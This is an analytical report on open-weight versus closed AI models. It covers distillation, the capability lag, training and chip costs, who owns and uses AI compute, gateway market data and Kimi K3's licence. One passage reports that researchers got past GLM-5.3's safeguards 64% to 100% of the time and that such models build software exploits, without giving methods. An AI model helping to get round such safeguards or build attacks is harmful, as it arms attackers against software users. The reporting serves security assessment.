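Open models stay this close with far less computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. One explanation is distillation, or training on closed models' answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Anthropic's accusation against its competitors and Graphistry's suspicion, which is based on the model's behaviour, do not show how much distillation helped.

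Ho tries to estimate that from public cases of distillation. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics exam, while the smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Ho calls this and similar evidence patchy, but guesses from it that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for one narrow skill.

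Even with distillation, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well on many kinds of task. Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy other models. They also learn from published research and from people who change jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But the leading laboratories can read the open developers' papers too, so Ho doubts that shared ideas do much to close a tenfold gap.

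If open models depend mainly on distillation, a laboratory can delay its imitators by keeping its best model to itself. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is some evidence against this. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits (programs that attack a flaw in software) without human help. But GLM-5.3 scores 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, and Z.ai could have learned from other closed models that were on sale.

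Kimi K3 is evidence for the opposite conclusion. It did far worse than American models in CAISI's tests of building exploits, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another model's answers would be weakest where it had seen few of them. But K3 would also be weak at building exploits if Moonshot hadn't trained it much on hacking, so the result is inconclusive.

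### What a short lag gives outsiders

A few months' delay matters a lot to someone competing with the leaders, because the leaders will have a better model by the time the weights arrive, but it matters little for a task that needs a fixed level of ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker doesn't need the world's best model for that, and neither does a company that wants routine programming done. The company may also pay much less by using an open model. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI's average cost was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

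The developer of an open-weight model can't reliably stop misuse. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. AISI therefore treats the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

Outsiders depend on developers' decisions to publish weights, however short the lag. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Ho saw signs that Alibaba was moving the same way, while Baidu had started publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all open-weight and came from five different Chinese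 companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). It would matter little if one of the five stopped publishing, but the Chinese government has power over all of them. Without the Chinese models, and if no other country had published anything better than Amazon's two-day-old Ergo, the lag on 3 December would have been at least Ergo's 177 days.

Weights that are already public stay available, but they fall behind as newer models improve. If every developer stopped publishing weights for a year and closed models kept improving on Mozilla's trend, the leaders' advantage in task length would grow from 1.74 times to about eight times.

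## Counts of who trains and who holds the chips

When one developer stops publishing its weights, the effect depends on how many others could train a similar model. The largest known training run, for the Grok 4 model that Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. An H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips averaged 35% of that speed and cost $2 an hour each, the run would take 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. At that speed, the 200,000 chips that xAI had in its Colossus 1 data centre by February 2025 would take 12 weeks.

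### What it costs to be a trainer

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same formula but assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of top speed during pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. Those ranges would put the cost of Grok 4's training run between $600 million and $2.8 billion. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's own cost estimates, which count energy and wear on hardware instead of rent. As of July 2026, the most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

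In 2024, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A company may already have spent that much on a run. Training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that trend implies a run several times larger than Grok 4's by late 2026. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their most expensive models, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

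A trainer must also pay for experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. Final runs took 23% of the research computation bill at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, so a company should expect its total bill to be roughly four to ten times the cost of its final runs. However, the two Chinese companies' total bills were only $141 million and $216 million over a year.

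### Twelve developers

By the same arithmetic as for Grok 4, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act, costs only about $16 million on rented chips. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above that threshold, from 12 developers. Seven of the developers were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), one French (Mistral) and one Saudi (Aramco). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models.

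The list is a poor count of today's frontier trainers. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a developer could get onto the list with a model that took half as many. DeepSeek isn't on the list even though its R1 model matched o1, because R1 took less computation than the list requires. The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI often had to infer a model's training computation from its benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and another 22 models may belong on the list.

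Only two of the 33 models have estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its slower and faster scenarios. By then 10²⁶ will be well below the largest run, so a better measure of the frontier is the number of notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, which has a historical median of three.

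The *AI Index* uses a broader count, listing 95 notable models for 2025. American organisations produced 50 of them, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean organisations 5. Companies made 87 of the 95, and universities working alone made one. A model can be notable because researchers cite it often, so many of the 95 were far from the frontier.

### Who owns the chips

A few very large companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading trainers, rent nearly all the computing capacity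 they use from hyperscalers and smaller clouds such as CoreWeave.

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides this between the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's fast-growing budget, which seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It then adds the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. These account for nearly 4 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owns. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity to perform as many 8-bit operations per second as one H100.)

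### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five frontier developers had available for research, training and serving, regardless of who owned the chips. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, with earlier figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | December 2024 | December 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
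|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The figure for OpenAI rests on the best evidence, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. The 1.9 gigawatts could therefore run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix, so its estimate falls between the two. As a check, it converted OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 into chips at market prices and got 1.64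 million.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It starts with a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a lower figure, but Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added most of them late in the year.

To estimate how many chips Google DeepMind uses, Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips. It estimates about 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running. Google has said roughly half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which comes to 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for Meta rests on a similar guess about how much of its capacity goes to recommending posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's chips are easier to count because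 most are in two data centres in Memphis, though the documentation gives a median of 635,000 rather than 615,000.

### Why five developers probably use less than half

The median estimates for the five developers in December 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but some were still in transit or waiting for installation. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If chips take six months, only 12 million were running. The developers' share would then be 51% if their total stayed at 6.1 million, but about 47% after accounting for the fewer chips Google and Meta would have had running.

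Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached the same conclusion with earlier estimates. Nobody has a full breakdown of the compute that frontier developers don't use. Google and Meta use large numbers of chips for recommendations, and other chips run open-weight models, smaller developers' models, image generators and biology software, so not all of this compute is available for serving language models. Much of it is also committed under long contracts.

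Ownership is therefore more concentrated than use, but use is becoming more concentrated too. The five developers had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. In 2025, the total stock of chips sold roughly tripled, and the developers' share of it rose from about 22% to 31%. These shares are measured in operations per second. OpenAI's share of the world's serving capacity may be larger than its share by this measure, because it has many of Nvidia's newer chips, which are better at serving than their operations per second would indicate.

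### Moving chips between research and serving

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. If that includes the $5 billion that Denain and Wu give for research and development, about three quarters went to research and about $1.8 billion to serving. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $8 billion on each, so spending on serving grew more than fourfold in a year and spending on research grew by about 60%. Most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 still went to research and training.

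A company can often move chips between serving customers and research, because the same H100 can answer customers' questions, run experiments or generate answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek moved chips to research at night, when demand from customers fell. When demand is high, serving customers leaves fewer chips for research.

Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI can't reassign those chips to research. Location also makes it harder to move chips to training, because a large pre-training run works best on one site. The largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. At the speed assumed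 above, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in 24 days.

### If two companies keep growing faster

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly use could become concentrated with a simple calculation about OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the two together have 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their capacity quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world total triples. Each year their share is multiplied by 4/3:

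- Share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

After two and a half years the share is 41%, and after five it is 84%. It would pass 100% after about 5.6 years, so the two growth rates can't both continue that long.

The starting share is slightly high, because the two companies had 2.9 million H100-equivalents in the table above, or 18% of 16 million. The result depends much more on the growth rates, and the evidence on them has changed since Epoch AI published the illustration in May 2026. Epoch AI later found that the capacity the world adds each quarter had grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips usually get about 30% more cost-effective each year, so three times the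 spending could buy OpenAI almost four times the capacity. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and if they stay high, the same spending may buy only three times the capacity.

| Yearly growth of the two companies | Yearly growth of the world total | Time for their share to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 years |
| 3× | 3× | Never |

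The two companies can expand their computing capacity faster than the world total grows only by taking a larger share of new capacity or by buying out existing users, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. Google, Meta and others are competing for the same chips, and demand for open-weight models may also be growing.

Once there is little left to take, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, as listed in *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concluded from Anthropic's plans that a lack of money was unlikely to be the first limit on growth.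 The illustration is best read as a warning that a few years of modestly faster growth would change who uses most of the world's chips.

### Which countries have them

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, looked at where customers could rent chips rather than who owned them. In October 2023 they checked every cloud region offered by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A region is a group of data centres where customers can choose to run their work. They sorted countries by the best Nvidia chips available there, treating the A100 and H100 as suitable for training and the older V100, from 2017, as more suitable for inference.

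| Group | Chips on offer | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Britain and France |
| Compute South | V100 only | 13, including Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | The rest of the world |

Nine countries in the last group, including Spain and the United Arab Emirates, had cloud regions but none with AI chips. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but only the United States and the Netherlands offered the H100, then the most powerful AI chip.

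Experts the researchers interviewed suggested that inference chips had spread further because being near users matters more for inference than for training. A developer in Brazil can send a training job to the United States and wait for the result, but a voice assistant in Brazil has to answer quickly, so its operator benefits from a nearby server. Export controls explain much of China's lack of newer chips, but not why so many other countries also had older ones.

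The census shows whether a region offered a chip but not how many it had, so a country in the Compute North might have too few for a large training run. It also leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips. And the dividing line is out of date. Eight H100s can't hold Kimi K3, so a country with only V100s can use them to serve smaller models but not the best open ones.

A country doesn't necessarily have full control over the data centres on its territory. An American operator abroad, for example, must follow local law but also answer to the US government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share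 of investment was 56%. The true shares could be quite different, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, and Chinese projects are particularly hard to find.

### How much more widely serving has spread

Many more organisations can serve a large model than can train one at the frontier, because serving takes far less equipment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 connected chips for K3. If those are GB300s, they equal about 160 H100s in 8-bit operations. Completing Grok 4's training run in 12 weeks takes 200,000 H100s, or 1,250 times as much. The roughly 10 million H100-equivalents that the five frontier developers don't use would be enough for about 60,000 of these K3 systems. The real number could be far lower, because many of those chips are too old or already in use.

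But this count includes everyone who could run a model at all. Heim's argument depends on the amount of serving capacity, which is much less widely spread. A new host can rent 64 chips, but five companies own most of the world's capacity, and two of them, Google and Meta, train frontier models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips but still have access to far more capacity than a typical independent host.

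China illustrates Heim's other point, that a country with few chips can still train good models. Chinese companies together owned just over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly fewer than Anthropic alone was using. Even with some rented and smuggled capacity, that is very little for a country whose developers have published most of the best open-weight models. Once they publish the weights, companies elsewhere can serve those models on chips the developers could not have bought.

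## Market data on who serves AI models and who is paid

Customers now send a lot of work to open-weight models, but most of their money still goes to the developers of closed ones. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that lets customers' software reach hundreds of models through one connection. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens in August 2026 but accounted for only 14% of the spending. Anthropic alone received 64% of the spending.

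### Tokens and dollars

If customers paid $100 for 100 million tokens, divided in those proportions, open-weight models would process 56 million tokens for $14, or 25 cents per million. The other models would process 44 million for $86, or $1.95 per million. Tokens from closed models therefore cost about 7.8 times as much on average. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives the same figure. Because Vercel rounds its percentages, the true ratio could be between 7.4 and 8.3.

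Customers buy different models for different work, so this is not the price difference between two equally good models. OpenAI's own models show a similar spread. From 4 to 16 September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol processed 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and accounted for 71% of the spending, so they cost 6.6 times as much per token as OpenAI's other models. The spread is even wider among open-weight models. According to Vercel, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models in July.

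Token share is the fraction of all text that a group of models handles, and spending share is the fraction of customers' money spent on them. A company might use a cheap model to sort a million emails and an expensive one to repair the program that sorts them. The cheap model would then handle most of the company's tokens, even if the expensive one accounted for most of its bill.

The ratio has varied from month to month. The June figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the last column is calculated from the shares.

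| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of closed tokens relative to open-weight ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9.8 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

The average price of a token on the gateway fell by 23.2% in August. If the average prices of open-weight and closed models had stayed at their July levels, the shift towards open-weight models would have lowered the overall average by about 24%. Customers paid less per token because they chose cheaper models, and closed models as a group did not get cheaper.

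Anthropic received at least 61% of spending in every month from December to August, while the open-weight share of tokens rose from under 10% to 56%. Open-weight models seem to have taken share mostly from cheap closed ones. Google had nearly 40% of tokens in April and DeepSeek less than 1%, but DeepSeek overtook Google in July. By October the open-weight share had passed 70%, according to heise online (2026).

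### How many companies sell the same model

OpenRouter runs a larger public marketplace. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses its data to study competition between hosts. The data cover prices from July 2023 and usage from January to December 2025, when OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens. Two of the four economists who wrote the paper work for Microsoft and one works for Amazon, and both companies sell inference.

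The number of inference providers that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. The number of organisations creating models roughly doubled during 2025, to 85, but only 10 of them made closed models, a number unchanged since April.

In late 2025, most closed models had a single seller. Fourteen open models had at least 10 sellers, and some had more than 20, but 137 open models had only one. Publishing the weights allows other companies to compete, but they have little reason to set up a model that few people want.

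*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) covers OpenRouter from May to September 2025. In its data, DeepSeek-V3 was available from 16 hosts, while GPT-5 was available only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings (one from Anthropic, one from Amazon and three from Google), all at the same price, and Nagle and Yue infer that Anthropic set it. If so, the number of listings overstates how many companies controlled the price.

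Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern across the marketplace. They divided the standard deviation of each model's prices by the average price, which gives zero if all sellers charge the same. The result was usually close to zero for closed models but reached 1.7 for open models. Hosts of Kimi K3, however, now charge nearly uniform prices. Open models' prices also changed more often, with 10.5% changing in a given week, weighted by usage, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

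One reason customers pay more for identical weights is speed. About 14% of the offers were more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and faster hosts tended to charge more. Customers may also pay for reliability or for a host that won't keep their data, and the quality of answers can differ between hosts.

To compare open and closed models of similar ability, Demirer and colleagues related the logarithm of each model's price to its score on an Artificial Analysis index, its age and other features. Being open lowered the logarithm by about 2, which means an open model cost about 87% less than a closed model with the same score (e⁻² ≈ 13.5% of the price). Other versions of the calculation give savings of 85% to 91%. The comparison depends on the benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of open models.

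Hosts of the same model gain little by undercutting each other. In Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens, which raises its revenue by only about 1%. Competition would be fiercer if customers cared only about price, because the cheapest host would then win nearly all of them. Some of the increase in sales comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts unless the customer picks one. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, and companies may respond more over several months.

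Price seems to matter even less between different models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides some of the effect of price.

### Whether customers switch

Customers on Vercel's gateway change models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models there have a half-life of six weeks and that most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. Almost 13% of the gateway's paying teams used Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that makes structured decisions for other software, within 24 hours of its release.

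Customers who change models often stay with the same developer. In August, nine out of ten teams using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cut back on it. The most common replacement was Opus 5, also from Anthropic, which costs about half as much per token. Fable 5's share of all gateway spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9% in a month, but Anthropic's share was still 64%.

Demirer and colleagues saw the same thing on OpenRouter when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as many tokens as the new model gained, while usage of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens, and none of them had been available in February. Yet Google and Anthropic together had more than half of the tokens until September. That autumn xAI took a large share from both with a model for programmers,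 but the leading developers still change far less often than the leading models.

Companies that buy through Microsoft's Azure cloud appear less inclined to spread their use across models. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the share that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to about 50%. Most of those companies still sent over 90% of their tokens to one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were only trying out the others. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's closed models at the time, so these records would not show whether a company also bought Claude elsewhere.

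Some counts of companies that use several providers are easy to misread. Databricks, which runs another gateway for large companies, counts every provider a company has used since 20 July 2026. A company that tried Gemini once in July and has used only Claude since then would still count as having two providers in November.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved in the summer of 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones. For each closed model, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark, then assumed all the closed model's usage moved to it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet GPT-4.1 processed far more tokens. Across all such pairs, switching would have cut average prices by about 70%. They extrapolate this to savings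 of $24.8 billion a year for the whole market.

Customers weren't necessarily wasting that $24.8 billion. Nagle and Yue suggest that they may have trusted the closed brands more, found it costly to switch, or been unwilling to use foreign models. The benchmarks might also not have measured something customers cared about. Some of this resistance to open models has since weakened, at least among gateway users. Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, finds developers increasingly willing to use open models in production, although these models still handle only a fraction of all inference. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026, measured by tokens, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

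### The size of the open-model business

Nagle and Yue calculate that open models handled about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 but earned about 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $142,000 on the main open models and $4.2 million on the closed ones. Anthropic's models accounted for $2.7 million, or 62% of the total, almost the same share as they had on Vercel's gateway a year later.

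The two OpenRouter studies disagree about how popular open models became that summer. Nagle and Yue report that open models' share of tokens varied between 15% and 30%. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, but later say that it reached 45% in August 2025 before falling to 25% in December. Small changes in these shares mean little, since careful studies of a single marketplace can differ.

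OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate its 2025 revenue at about $182 million and the whole market's at $35 billion to $60 billion, depending on the method. If open models earned 4% of revenue across the market, their 2025 sales were about $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion.

In November 2026, Lambert (2026) asked in *How big is the open model economy today?* whether open-model inference was negligible compared with that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lambert, who writes about open models, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" and relies mainly on token volumes disclosed by three specialised hosts, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. Fireworks had just announced that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day through customers' customised models. Lambert expects Fireworks's total, including ordinary models, to be well above 100 trillion tokens a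 day.

Revenue depends on price as well as these volumes. At 100 trillion tokens a day, each cent charged per million tokens brings in $365 million a year, so Fireworks would earn $1.8 billion a year at 5 cents and $18 billion at 50 cents. The price depends on how large the customers' models are and how much of their input Fireworks has already stored.

Vercel's records show that customers of its gateway spent less than a fifteenth as much on all open-weight models as on Anthropic's in June, but more than a fifth as much by August. Open-weight models probably account for a smaller proportion of spending in the wider market, because Anthropic and OpenAI also sell directly to large companies and to millions of subscribers.

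### Asking the buyers

Surveys can reach companies that don't use a gateway. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold about 88% of American companies' API use. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and, as Nagle and Yue note, in OpenRouter. Its investment in Anthropic gives it an interest in showing Anthropic in the lead, but Anthropic is also well ahead in the spending records from both gateways.

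Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate of the market's size also relies on Menlo, which surveyed technical leaders at 150 companies in 2025. In a random sample of that size, a result of 50% could be off by about 8 points in either direction by chance. Respondents may also have a better memory of which models their company uses than of how much it spends on each.

The 88% describes whose models companies use. It doesn't show how many companies serve those models, because a company that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud is still using an Anthropic model.

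Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, has the opposite interest. Its 2026 survey of developers, run with the research firm SlashData, found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production (use in a finished product or service) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers who had given up on open models more often blamed the work of running them than the cost.

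These answers are hard to compare with the traffic records because Mozilla's 79% includes any developer who has tried an open model, however many tokens it processed. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, when such models handled 29% of its tokens. A few heavy users may therefore have produced much of that traffic.

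### Business that the records miss

Gateway users are unusual customers because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's users as disproportionately young companies that build apps, and programming made up nearly half of recent tokens. Nagle and Yue think these users are probably more willing than most to try open models.

OpenRouter's data omit any use that doesn't pass through its gateway. They miss open-model use when, for example, a bank runs Kimi K3 on its own chips, and closed-model use when a bank buys GPT-6 directly from OpenAI or someone pays for a ChatGPT subscription. Nagle and Yue expect that, on balance, the data overstate the role of open models, but nobody can check this without records from private data centres.

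The spending figures are also partly estimates. Nagle and Yue multiply tokens by the lowest price listed for each model, and Demirer and colleagues could not see discounts for stored input. Databricks also uses list prices and warns that the results are not the amounts it bills. If large customers negotiate discounts on closed models, those models' true share of spending is lower than these calculations suggest.

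The gateways usually group usage by the model's developer, which is a bigger problem for working out who gets paid. Databricks lists tokens from the GLM models under Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, even when Databricks hosts the models itself. If a customer pays an American host to run GLM 5.3, Z.ai may receive none of the money. A rising share of usage for Chinese models can therefore mean more income for American companies. Anthropic, by contrast, sets the price of Claude wherever customers buy it and can negotiate a share of what its cloud partners earn.

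### Many sellers, fewer independent ones

Counting sellers also overstates how many companies control the chips. Suppose that 12 of the 16 hosts of DeepSeek-V3 rented from three clouds and the other four owned their machines. A customer would see 16 offers, but only seven companies would control the chips. The actual split between renters and owners isn't public. Demirer and colleagues think even OpenAI and Anthropic probably run their own services on chips from the major clouds, and five companies own most of the world's AI chips.

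The marketplace can also gain power. OpenRouter's software chooses the host when the customer doesn't, so a change to its rules could quickly move business from one host to another. Customers can deal with hosts directly, but they then have to set up and compare each connection themselves. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 2,500. Anthropic accounted for 64% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August, which adds 64², or 4,096, to the gateway's index. The other companies' shares can only raise that total, so spending is at least as concentrated as if about 2.4 equal companies shared it, even though Vercel offers hundreds of models.

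If one DeepSeek-V3 host refuses a customer, the customer can move to any of the other 15, and DeepSeek can't prevent it. When DeepSeek raised its own output prices between 2.3-fold and 4.6-fold on 16 August 2026, other hosts were free to charge less for any weights it had already published. But if Anthropic withdraws a Claude model, the listings at Amazon and Google disappear too. If one of the large clouds stopped renting to independent hosts, several apparent competitors could go offline on the same day.

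Many sellers therefore share power over the price and availability of a popular open-weight model, though probably fewer than the listings suggest. They have almost no power over closed models, which still account for most of the spending, and they can't produce the next open model if its developer decides not to release the weights.

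## Cases in which one layer limited the other

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026 under a licence that lets Moonshot decide which large companies may sell access to the model. Nothing technical stops a host from downloading K3 and serving it without permission, so Moonshot's control over hosts depends on contracts and courts.

### Kimi K3's licence

The K3 licence lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model without paying, provided they keep the copyright notice and obey the law. But a company that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. All the group's revenue counts, whether or not it comes from K3. Amazon sells access to models through its cloud, so it would need an agreement even to put K3 in its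 shopping app.

Moonshot calls this business "Model as a Service". The term means giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), with real control over the inputs, the settings or the training data. It excludes companies that only pass requests on to someone else's servers and those that build K3 into particular features of a finished product, such as a programming tool.

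A separate clause requires the owner of any product that uses K3 to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot's K2 models came with only this display rule, as Willison (2026) notes in *13 posts tagged "kimi"*.

Internal use is exempt from both conditions. A bank can run K3 on its own machines for its staff without paying Moonshot, as long as outsiders don't get the model, its outputs or its capabilities. Companies that use K3 through Moonshot's own service or a certified partner are also exempt, so a partner's customers don't need their own agreement with Moonshot.

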